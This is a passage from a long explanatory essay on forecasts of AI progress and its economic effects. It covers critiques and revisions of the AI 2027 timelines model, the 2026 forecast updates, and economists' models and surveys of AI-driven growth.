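Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Using the higher threshold delays the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only 8 months on the model's superexponential curve. The assumed acceleration therefore keeps the forecast dates closer together despite a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do.

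The model then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and shortened the whole period to account for AI speeding up research. In Lifland's version, AI already made research 1.1 times as fast, and this multiplier would rise to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. The adjustment applied to every curve, so progress accelerated in calendar time even in the runs labelled exponential. With Lifland's numbers, the median date was August 2027.

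### What happens if the starting value is absurd

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever horizon it starts from. This is because the formula given earlier (4.5 months ÷ 0.1) does not include the starting horizon. titotal also pointed out that the 10% reduction, one of the most influential numbers in the model, was a fixed value with no range.

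Another reader tested the model by replacing the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The 36 extra doublings would take 13 years on an exponential curve at the central doubling time, but they add only eight months on the superexponential curve, even with Lifland's 10-year threshold.

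Peter Johnson, another critic, explained how this affects the median. If the superexponential runs, 45% of the total, all finish within a few years, only one in eleven of the remaining runs has to finish in that period for the median to fall there too. Evidence about current AI abilities has little influence on such a forecast.

Lifland first answered that a median of 2035 was very different from one of 2027. He then conceded that the model's behaviour at very low starting values was probably wrong, since he would have given rapid acceleration a much lower probability if AI systems could do so little. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) later argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

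Applying their rule to the nanosecond test means tracing the curve back 36 doublings from 15 minutes. The first doubling then takes about 16 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 163 years. This fixes the problem with the equation, but the original model treated the starting horizon and doubling time as separate inputs, so the user had to know to change both.

### The case for accelerating growth

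The two sides also disagreed about whether the model should include the acceleration at all. One of Lifland and Kokotajlo's two main arguments for including it is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite task time horizon, because METR measures task length by how long people take. If AI can reach that point with finite computing power, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

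Their other argument is that later doublings in task length should be easier because they depend on more general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. They expect these general skills to carry over from one long task to another.

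titotal doubted that this applies to AI systems trained on large numbers of examples. There are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones, and a year-long project may call for expertise that nobody can pick up from a tutorial.

The argument from infinity does not establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential for years and then speed up sharply, although they think a gradual change is more likely. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the model, he found that the model's curve accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept the equation because he could not find a better one that was equally simple.

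Johnson also raised a problem of double counting. The original write-up cited the recent speed-up in METR's data as evidence for superexponential growth, but the model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same data. Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct. They are in principle, but the same few data points can't establish both. Lifland and Kokotajlo later agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and relied on the conceptual arguments instead.

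### An error found by running the model backwards

When titotal ran a forecasting model backward in time, the research multiplier fell below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI assistance had once made research slower than no AI at all.

The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the multiplier between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway through, it used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

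Lifland had meant to apply the calculation to the *extra* speed, meaning the amount above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The intended version can never fall below 1. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that fixing this bug alone moves the median about nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal's and Johnson's criticisms, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

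Lifland had already released a revised version in mid-2025 that replaced the 10% reduction with a range and let the acceleration begin at longer horizons. titotal objected that the changes added complexity but no evidence.

titotal also examined the second model, which its makers preferred. It was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In the code, however, the forecasters entered the date when AI would master the benchmark by hand. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have explained this, but defended adjusting a fit by judgement. A curve fitted freely to the scores levelled off at about 0.5, even though reference solutions to the tasks scored 1.0.

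titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on models with so little support. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that some decisions depend on AI dates whether or not people model them. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, makes an implicit forecast by ignoring the question.

### Rebuilding the model

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model represents the feedback loop in much more detail:

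1. It multiplies training computation by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. It converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, and extends this to the task time horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs.
3. As effective compute approaches that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks.
4. The model combines coding labour with computing power for experiments, and multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
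5. This research effort makes the software more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last, and the calculation starts again.

The change of model had a large effect. With every number at Lifland's median, the old superexponential version gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while the new model gave December 2031. Compared with the old exponential version, which gave September 2028, the delay was a little over three years. The project divided the five-year difference into four parts:

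| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI has less effect on research before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the task time horizon | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years in the top row come partly from a mistake about returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast permanently. That leaves out the fact that improvements get harder to find. The same row includes lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, and the interpolation bug accounts for about half of that reduction.

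The new model also changed what the forecasters expected after coding automation. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 2 in the feedback equation. In the new model, if progress comes only from improving research taste, Lifland's median numbers give r = 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 10 months with the old value and six and a half years with the new one.

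Successive doublings did not get faster in Lifland's median simulation, but they did in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model. The simulations also include growing computing power, which speeds up the slower cases. The new model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years.

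### Which numbers matter most

The project's sensitivity analysis measures how far the forecast moves when the model's inputs change. Three inputs most affect the date of the Automated Coder: how superexponential the growth in the task time horizon is, how fast the horizon is doubling now, and how long the horizon must be to reach that milestone. After the milestone, the most important input is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

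Using his own numbers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, which moved his Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2034. Then shortening the present doubling time to about four months brought the date back to 2030. The required horizon is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's central value was three years and Lifland's was more than a century, while one reviewer thought even three years was far more than automating coding would require.

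The same reviewer found that removing superexponential growth lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, although that setting was meant to affect only the period before the Automated Coder. One of the developers then delayed the Automated Coder to almost the same month by changing the present doubling time instead, and the later stage again took just over four years. This is probably because a later start falls in years when computing power grows more slowly in the model. The model's dates for the Automated Coder and superintelligence are therefore linked.

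### How the forecast moved in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. Both had expected the task time horizon to double every 5.5 months. After seeing METR's new task suite and results for several new AI models, Kokotajlo shortened this estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

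Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at his new rate. His shorter doubling time cuts the wait for any milestone on an exponential curve by 27%, so it saves more time when the milestone is further away.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on the task time horizon, because they did not know what value would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value would. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate when that milestone will be reached. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

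A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on present-day uplift, which is surprisingly hard to measure. The table changes only that number.

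| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low estimate from a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High estimate from the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

Both sources have known biases. METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

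A constant bias would matter less for the doubling time, which is based partly on the rise in Anthropic's survey answers from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs for each before seeing the resulting dates. The agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and, in the full model, the methods differ only in how they determine the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

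According to the AI Futures Project, the August update also made the forecast explicitly conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier updates had been unclear about this, and the authors had interpreted the question differently. Comparisons with the older dates therefore mix changes in opinion with a change in the question.

### The November shift

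METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, moved the forecast again. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

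METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this finding into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

In a rough calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up produces a wide spread of dates. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 1.2 at the bottom of the range, 1.7 in the middle and 2.4 at the top. If the part of that factor above 1 doubles every five months (a rate borrowed from coding uplift), AI makes progress ten times as fast after about 26, 18 or 13 months, respectively. Uncertainty in this one measurement therefore spreads the date from December 2027 to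 January 2029, even with the doubling time and the shape of growth held fixed.

Anthropic withheld METR's most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

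Estimates of the speed-up also depend on which AI models they include. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index rose from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold when it included recent models that the company used internally. Without those models, the data also fitted a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

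thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and regards a plan that only works if it arrives that year as no better than one that assumes it won't. He would also be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore mostly about whether the milestone falls in 2027 or soon afterwards.

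Naam disagrees much more strongly, because workplace data from Google and OpenAI fall well short of the *AI 2027* scenario. His data measure the feedback loop's input, the research AI systems can do, while METR estimated its output, the pace at which new systems improve. The pace of progress could double even while AI still fails at most long research tasks, if it helps enough with short ones.

### A faster loop is not yet a self-sustaining one

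AI can speed up research even if the feedback loop cannot sustain itself. In the feedback equation, AI still speeds up research when r is 0.9, but each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before. Progress would keep its pace without additional chips and staff only if r is at least 1. AI companies keep adding both, so nobody has observed what would happen if they stopped. METR's estimate that AI causes most of the present acceleration is evidence that the loop is operating, but it does not show whether r is at least 1.

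Davidson and Houlden addressed this question by modeling a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. They estimated the returns mainly from past efficiency gains, meaning how much less computation later AI systems needed to match earlier ones. They raised these estimates to account for better performance with the same computation, and converted everything into an equivalent number of researchers working in parallel.

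The AI Futures Project instead estimated how quickly AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. The group thinks that better research taste would drive most of an intelligence explosion, and that counting extra workers is an unnatural way to express it, because a thousand average researchers may never think of the experiment that an outstanding one would choose. However, efficiency gains have a longer record than research taste, which the project had to estimate largely by analogy and from a small survey.

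The two models also treat an r below 1 differently. One assumes a fixed stock of chips, so the explosion fades. The AI Futures Model keeps adding computing power, so AI can still reach superintelligence, only later. A forecaster could therefore use the same value of r in both models and get different dates.

### What changing the numbers cannot test

Sensitivity tests show forecasters where better data would help most. The tests of the AI Futures Model give them good reason to measure coding uplift directly, since the required task time horizon is so hard to determine. Testing extreme values can also expose faults in the equations, as the nanosecond test did.

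An input can appear important only if somebody varies it. The original *AI 2027* model had no range for the 10% reduction, so its simulations treated one of its most influential assumptions as certain. The people who built the model usually choose the ranges, and a narrow range makes an input look unimportant.

Changing a model's numbers also doesn't change its equations. The original time-horizon model had no input for the computing power that experiments need, so no choice of settings could show the effect of a shortage. After the project added this input and made its other changes, the probability of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date fell from 50% to 9%, even though both figures used Lifland's estimates. By November 2026, the authors had moved their dates earlier again because of evidence of faster progress.

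Leaving a factor out of a model can make its forecast too early or too late. The AI Futures Model leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow AI progress. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will help design and manufacture chips, which would speed up the later stages.

titotal gave a simple demonstration of how much the choice of equation matters. He fitted the superexponential curve to METR's data again, this time letting its three numbers vary freely, and compared it with another accelerating curve that also had three. The two fitted the past almost equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity, while the other gave a task time horizon of a few months. Lifland found the slower curve less plausible, but that was a judgement about how AI develops, and varying the numbers in either equation could not have tested it.

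## Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth

To forecast AI's effect on the economy, a forecaster needs both a model of when AI will reach a milestone and a second model that turns AI ability into output. Published results for the next ten to fifteen years range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to total growth of at least 30% a year. Part of this gap comes from different inputs to the same formula, and the rest from different formulas.

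### A forecast from four numbers

The lowest estimate is a short calculation by an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, divides economic activity into tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of output:

productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving

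Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Each half of the formula splits in two, which gives four inputs. In Acemoglu's calculation, tasks that AI could affect make up 19.9% of GDP, and using AI pays off in 23% of them within ten years. It then saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 57% of the value these tasks add:

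0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

Acemoglu forecasts a gain of at most about 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The upper limit was 0.71% in the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and 0.66% in the published version. He suspects even this is too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while some of the later gains must come from tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

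Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and reconsidered three of the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
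| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Their middle estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Three factors multiply to produce that difference: 3.0 from the share of tasks exposed to AI, 2.2 from the share where using AI is profitable, and 1.5 from the cost saving. The low exposure figures come from studies that rate individual tasks, and the high ones from a study that rates the abilities each job requires.

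The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated where the technology would be cost-effective at current prices. Aghion and Bunel object that prices will change over ten years. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they recently had, the same study implies about 50%, and if they halve every year, about 80%. To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments. Aghion and Bunel added a third, on programmers, and used a later and larger result from one of the original two.

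Other economists using this approach also get results well above Acemoglu's. *AI Economics* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on records of how people use the company's Claude models. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to an abstract quoted in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). They start with Acemoglu's method and add a step that allows for differences between industries.

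Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with past technology booms, a method that needs no task data. If AI matches what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it matches the American computing boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8. After both booms, productivity growth fell below its earlier rate.

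Varying the parameters alone can therefore change the result almost twentyfold, but no choice of parameters makes this formula produce runaway growth. If AI did all the work in every task at no cost, the first three inputs would each be 1, and the gain would be 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. After that, the gains would stop. Aghion and Bunel note that their estimates leave out AI's effect on the production of new ideas, which could raise growth permanently.

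### The same progress with two elasticities

Hulten's theorem works for small savings because they have almost the same effect whatever the structure of the economy. The effect of large savings depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and the scarcer one limits output, but if it is above 1, the economy can rely increasingly on whichever task is plentiful.

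Suppose that an economy has only two tasks, one that AI can do and one that only people can do. The AI task accounts for a third of all spending. AI progress then multiplies the amount of it by m, while the amount of the human task stays the same. Output, relative to its starting level, is

Y = [2/3 + 1/3 × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/(3m)) when σ = 0.5 and to (2/3 + √m/3)² when σ = 2. It is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the cube root of m.

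| AI task multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 21.5 | 1,156 |
| Infinity | 1.50 | Infinity | Infinity |

A 10% improvement in the AI task raises output by about 3% in every column, so Acemoglu did not need to choose an elasticity. After a ten-thousandfold improvement, output in the last column is about 770 times as high as in the first.

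If the AI task doubles every year, output with σ = 0.5 grows by 20% in the first year but by less than 1% in the sixth, because the human task has become the bottleneck. With σ = 2, output grows by 30% in the first year and 71% in the sixth, and its growth rate approaches 100% a year, the growth rate of the AI task. The first-year figures are unrealistically high because the example assumes that every firm adopts AI at once. A forecaster with only first-year data would have trouble telling the two economies apart.

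### When machines can do all the work

The two-task example does not yet include feedback from output to AI. In ordinary growth models, a country that keeps adding machines runs short of workers to use them, so each new machine adds less than the one before. If AI can do every task, new machines bring their own labour and this limit disappears. The growth of the capital stock, and with it of output, is then

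growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Growth is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3%. If better technology doubles the output from each dollar of capital, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. If output per dollar of capital rises by 10% a year, the two doublings take about 14 years. If AI also does the research that improves the technology, as in the research feedback equation, the technology improves faster and faster.

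Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine a dozen arguments for and against AI automation causing explosive growth, which they define as about ten times the rate typical of today's leading economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". That figure includes the chance that widespread automation never happens, so the odds of explosive growth if it does happen must be higher.

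Erdil and Besiroglu argue that many of the objections fail because they lack numbers. For instance, land, energy and physical laws must limit growth at some point, but people who raise this objection rarely calculate whether the limit comes before or after a large acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against putting much confidence in their own odds, since the forecast extends economic models far beyond the conditions they were tested in.

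Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this reasoning into a simulation that anyone can run with their own settings. Investment in chips and research produces effective compute. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run the AI determines how many "digital workers" are available for them. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

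Several of the model's economic settings can slow the loop. Users can choose how strongly tasks complement each other, how costly it is to build up capital quickly, and whether production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land. The result therefore depends as much on these settings as on the AI ones.

In *GATE*, an all-knowing planner by default chooses investment to give people the best consumption over time. Real investors don't know how much computing power full automation will take, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research. Both limits should slow investment, and the model has optional settings to account for them. It leaves out shortages of training data, new tasks for people, and all technological progress unrelated to AI. Some of these omissions make growth too fast in the model, and others make it too slow.

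### Weak links

Other economists think that the tasks AI cannot do will hold growth back for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links because they limit growth as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, their formula for the gain is

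output multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply it to software and to half of all paid labour, their rough measure of cognitive work. The table also includes a case in which AI does 95% of everything.

| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all work | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

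With an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.5 (bottom row), the gain is still finite, but it is twentyfold, which would add about 10.5% a year if spread over 30 years.

Jones and Tonetti studied American growth since 1950 to find out how fast automation has proceeded. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If firms had stopped moving tasks from people to machines in 1950, 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

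They then simulated two scenarios. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of the whole private business sector, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer sector, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

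Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three assumptions about the last few tasks: that machines eventually do all of them, that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or that 3% stay human permanently. At the slower pace, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first, keeps speeding up in the second and falls back to a low rate in the third. In this model, weak links therefore delay explosive growth, but only a permanent one prevents it.

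When the human share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on a number Φ, which works much like r in the research feedback equation. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

For the private business sector, Φ is 0.95. With 1% population growth, that gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%.

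The data cannot determine Φ this precisely. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 28% of tasks in 2000 and 19% in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call a "heroic measurement". Their approximate formula then gives a Φ of 0.98. If the 2023 share had been 18.5%, Φ would be 1.02 and growth would eventually explode, though the forecast for the next few decades would hardly change.

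The paper is still in draft, and its results have changed. The February 2026 abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap between machines and people at 5 points a year or more, not 3. An essay from early March, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), cites output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

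Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by that year, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. He also disagrees with Jones about how much the tasks still done by humans will limit growth. That second disagreement is about the economy rather than AI, so better AI benchmarks could settle only the first.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

A survey can separate expectations about AI progress from expectations about its economic effects by asking people what would happen to the economy at a stated level of AI ability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030 and forecast growth under each level and overall.

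In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

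| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, even assuming AI outperforms people at most work by 2030. The most common reason economists gave was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

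In 2050, GDP on the economists' rapid path is about 25% higher than on their overall path. In the weak-link formula, unlimited cognitive work produces the same gain if the elasticity is about 0.36. This suggests that the typical economist reasons much like Jones and Tonetti, though the comparison is loose because the rapid scenario includes robots and the overall path already includes some AI.

The economists disagree about how likely the rapid AI scenario is, but this explains very little of their disagreement about growth. The lower and upper quartiles for the scenario's probability are 6.7% and 20%. Using the median growth forecasts, that difference changes expected growth for 2025–2029 by only about 0.13 percentage points. Their forecasts of growth if the rapid scenario happens differ by much more, with lower and upper quartiles of 2.9% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

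Karger and colleagues use the law of total variance to break down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI makes up 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which level AI will reach makes up 0.3%. The other 84% is the uncertainty each economist expressed about their own forecasts. That uncertainty is larger in the rapid scenario, where the median economist's 80% range for 2045–2049 runs from 1% to 7%.

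These shares contradict an earlier claim that economists and AI optimists differ mainly about AI, but the survey's design probably exaggerates the result. The scenarios are broad, so two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have quite different AI in mind, and their disagreement then counts as disagreement about economics. The survey also showed respondents the historical growth figures, which may have anchored their answers. The researchers capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, although some AI experts had predicted more. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the gap between these economists and people who expect 30% growth.

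A separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, considered the rapid scenario more likely but made almost the same economic forecasts. If that pattern holds, news of faster AI progress will change forecasts of AI milestones much more than forecasts of growth.

### The projections side by side

The next table shows the projections as annual figures. A plus sign marks growth that AI adds, and the other figures are total growth rates. For ten-year totals, the annual figure is the total divided by ten. Two rows come from work not yet described. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which is a scenario rather than a prediction, has GDP 32% higher by 2030, or about 7 percentage points a year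 if the gain builds up over four years.

| Projection | Target | Lead time | Assumed AI | Annual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 10 years | Affects 4.6% of GDP, at current prices | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | GDP | 10 years | Generative AI | +0.15 points |
| OECD economists | TFP | 10 years | Affects industries to different degrees | +0.3 to 0.9 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 10 years | Affects 30% of GDP and gets cheaper | +0.68 points |
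| Karger and colleagues, economists | GDP | To 2045–2049 | Each economist's own view | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | GDP | To 2045–2049 | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | Income per person | To 2075 | Continues past automation | 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | Income per person | To 2040 | All machines improve like computers | 9.6% |
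| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, extreme case | GDP | To 2030 | Transformative | About +7 points |
| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth | To 2040 | Automates work earlier than Jones assumes | At least 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Output | To 2100 | Automates most work | Even odds of roughly tenfold normal growth |

Some of these rows could both be right because they cover different situations. Acemoglu's figure is for AI that affects less than 5% of the economy over one decade, and Erdil and Besiroglu's is for AI that does most work at some point this century. The sharpest conflict is between the economists' 3.5% in the rapid scenario and Bayesian Investor's 30%, because both assume AI that can do most human work well before the forecast date.

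### What productivity data can show so far

Productivity statistics are not yet enough to distinguish between most of these models. In the baselines that Karger and colleagues use, American GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, TFP by about 1.0% and labour productivity by 1.9%. The computing boom of the late 1990s may have added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth, close to Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate for AI.

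The employment evidence is also mixed. One 2025 study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

Forecasters may have to wait more than a decade for growth figures to show which forecast is more accurate. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that TFP growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that its trend without AI is known. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's middle one are 0.61 points apart, so the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 11 years, when the ten-year forecasts will have expired.

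Faster scenarios are easier to check. In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, growth in income per person starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. The American economy was not on that path in 2025, but it could still join later if machines in other industries begin to improve as quickly as computers have.

Spending patterns could reveal the elasticity (σ) earlier than growth does. In the two-task economy, AI's task starts with a third of all spending. When its output doubles, that share falls to 20% if σ is 0.5 but rises to 41% if σ is 2, although total output differs by only about 8% between the two cases. Economists would have to follow the same tasks over time to see this, because economy-wide figures can hide it. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, better machines lower the economy's capital share of income while newly automated tasks raise it, and the two effects almost cancel out.

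## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

It may take a decade to find out which growth forecast was right, but many forecasts of AI test scores can already be checked against actual scores. Most of them covered only one to three years, so they show the size and direction of errors at short lead times. Records from other fields give some idea of how forecasts perform over decades.

### Scores on mathematics problems

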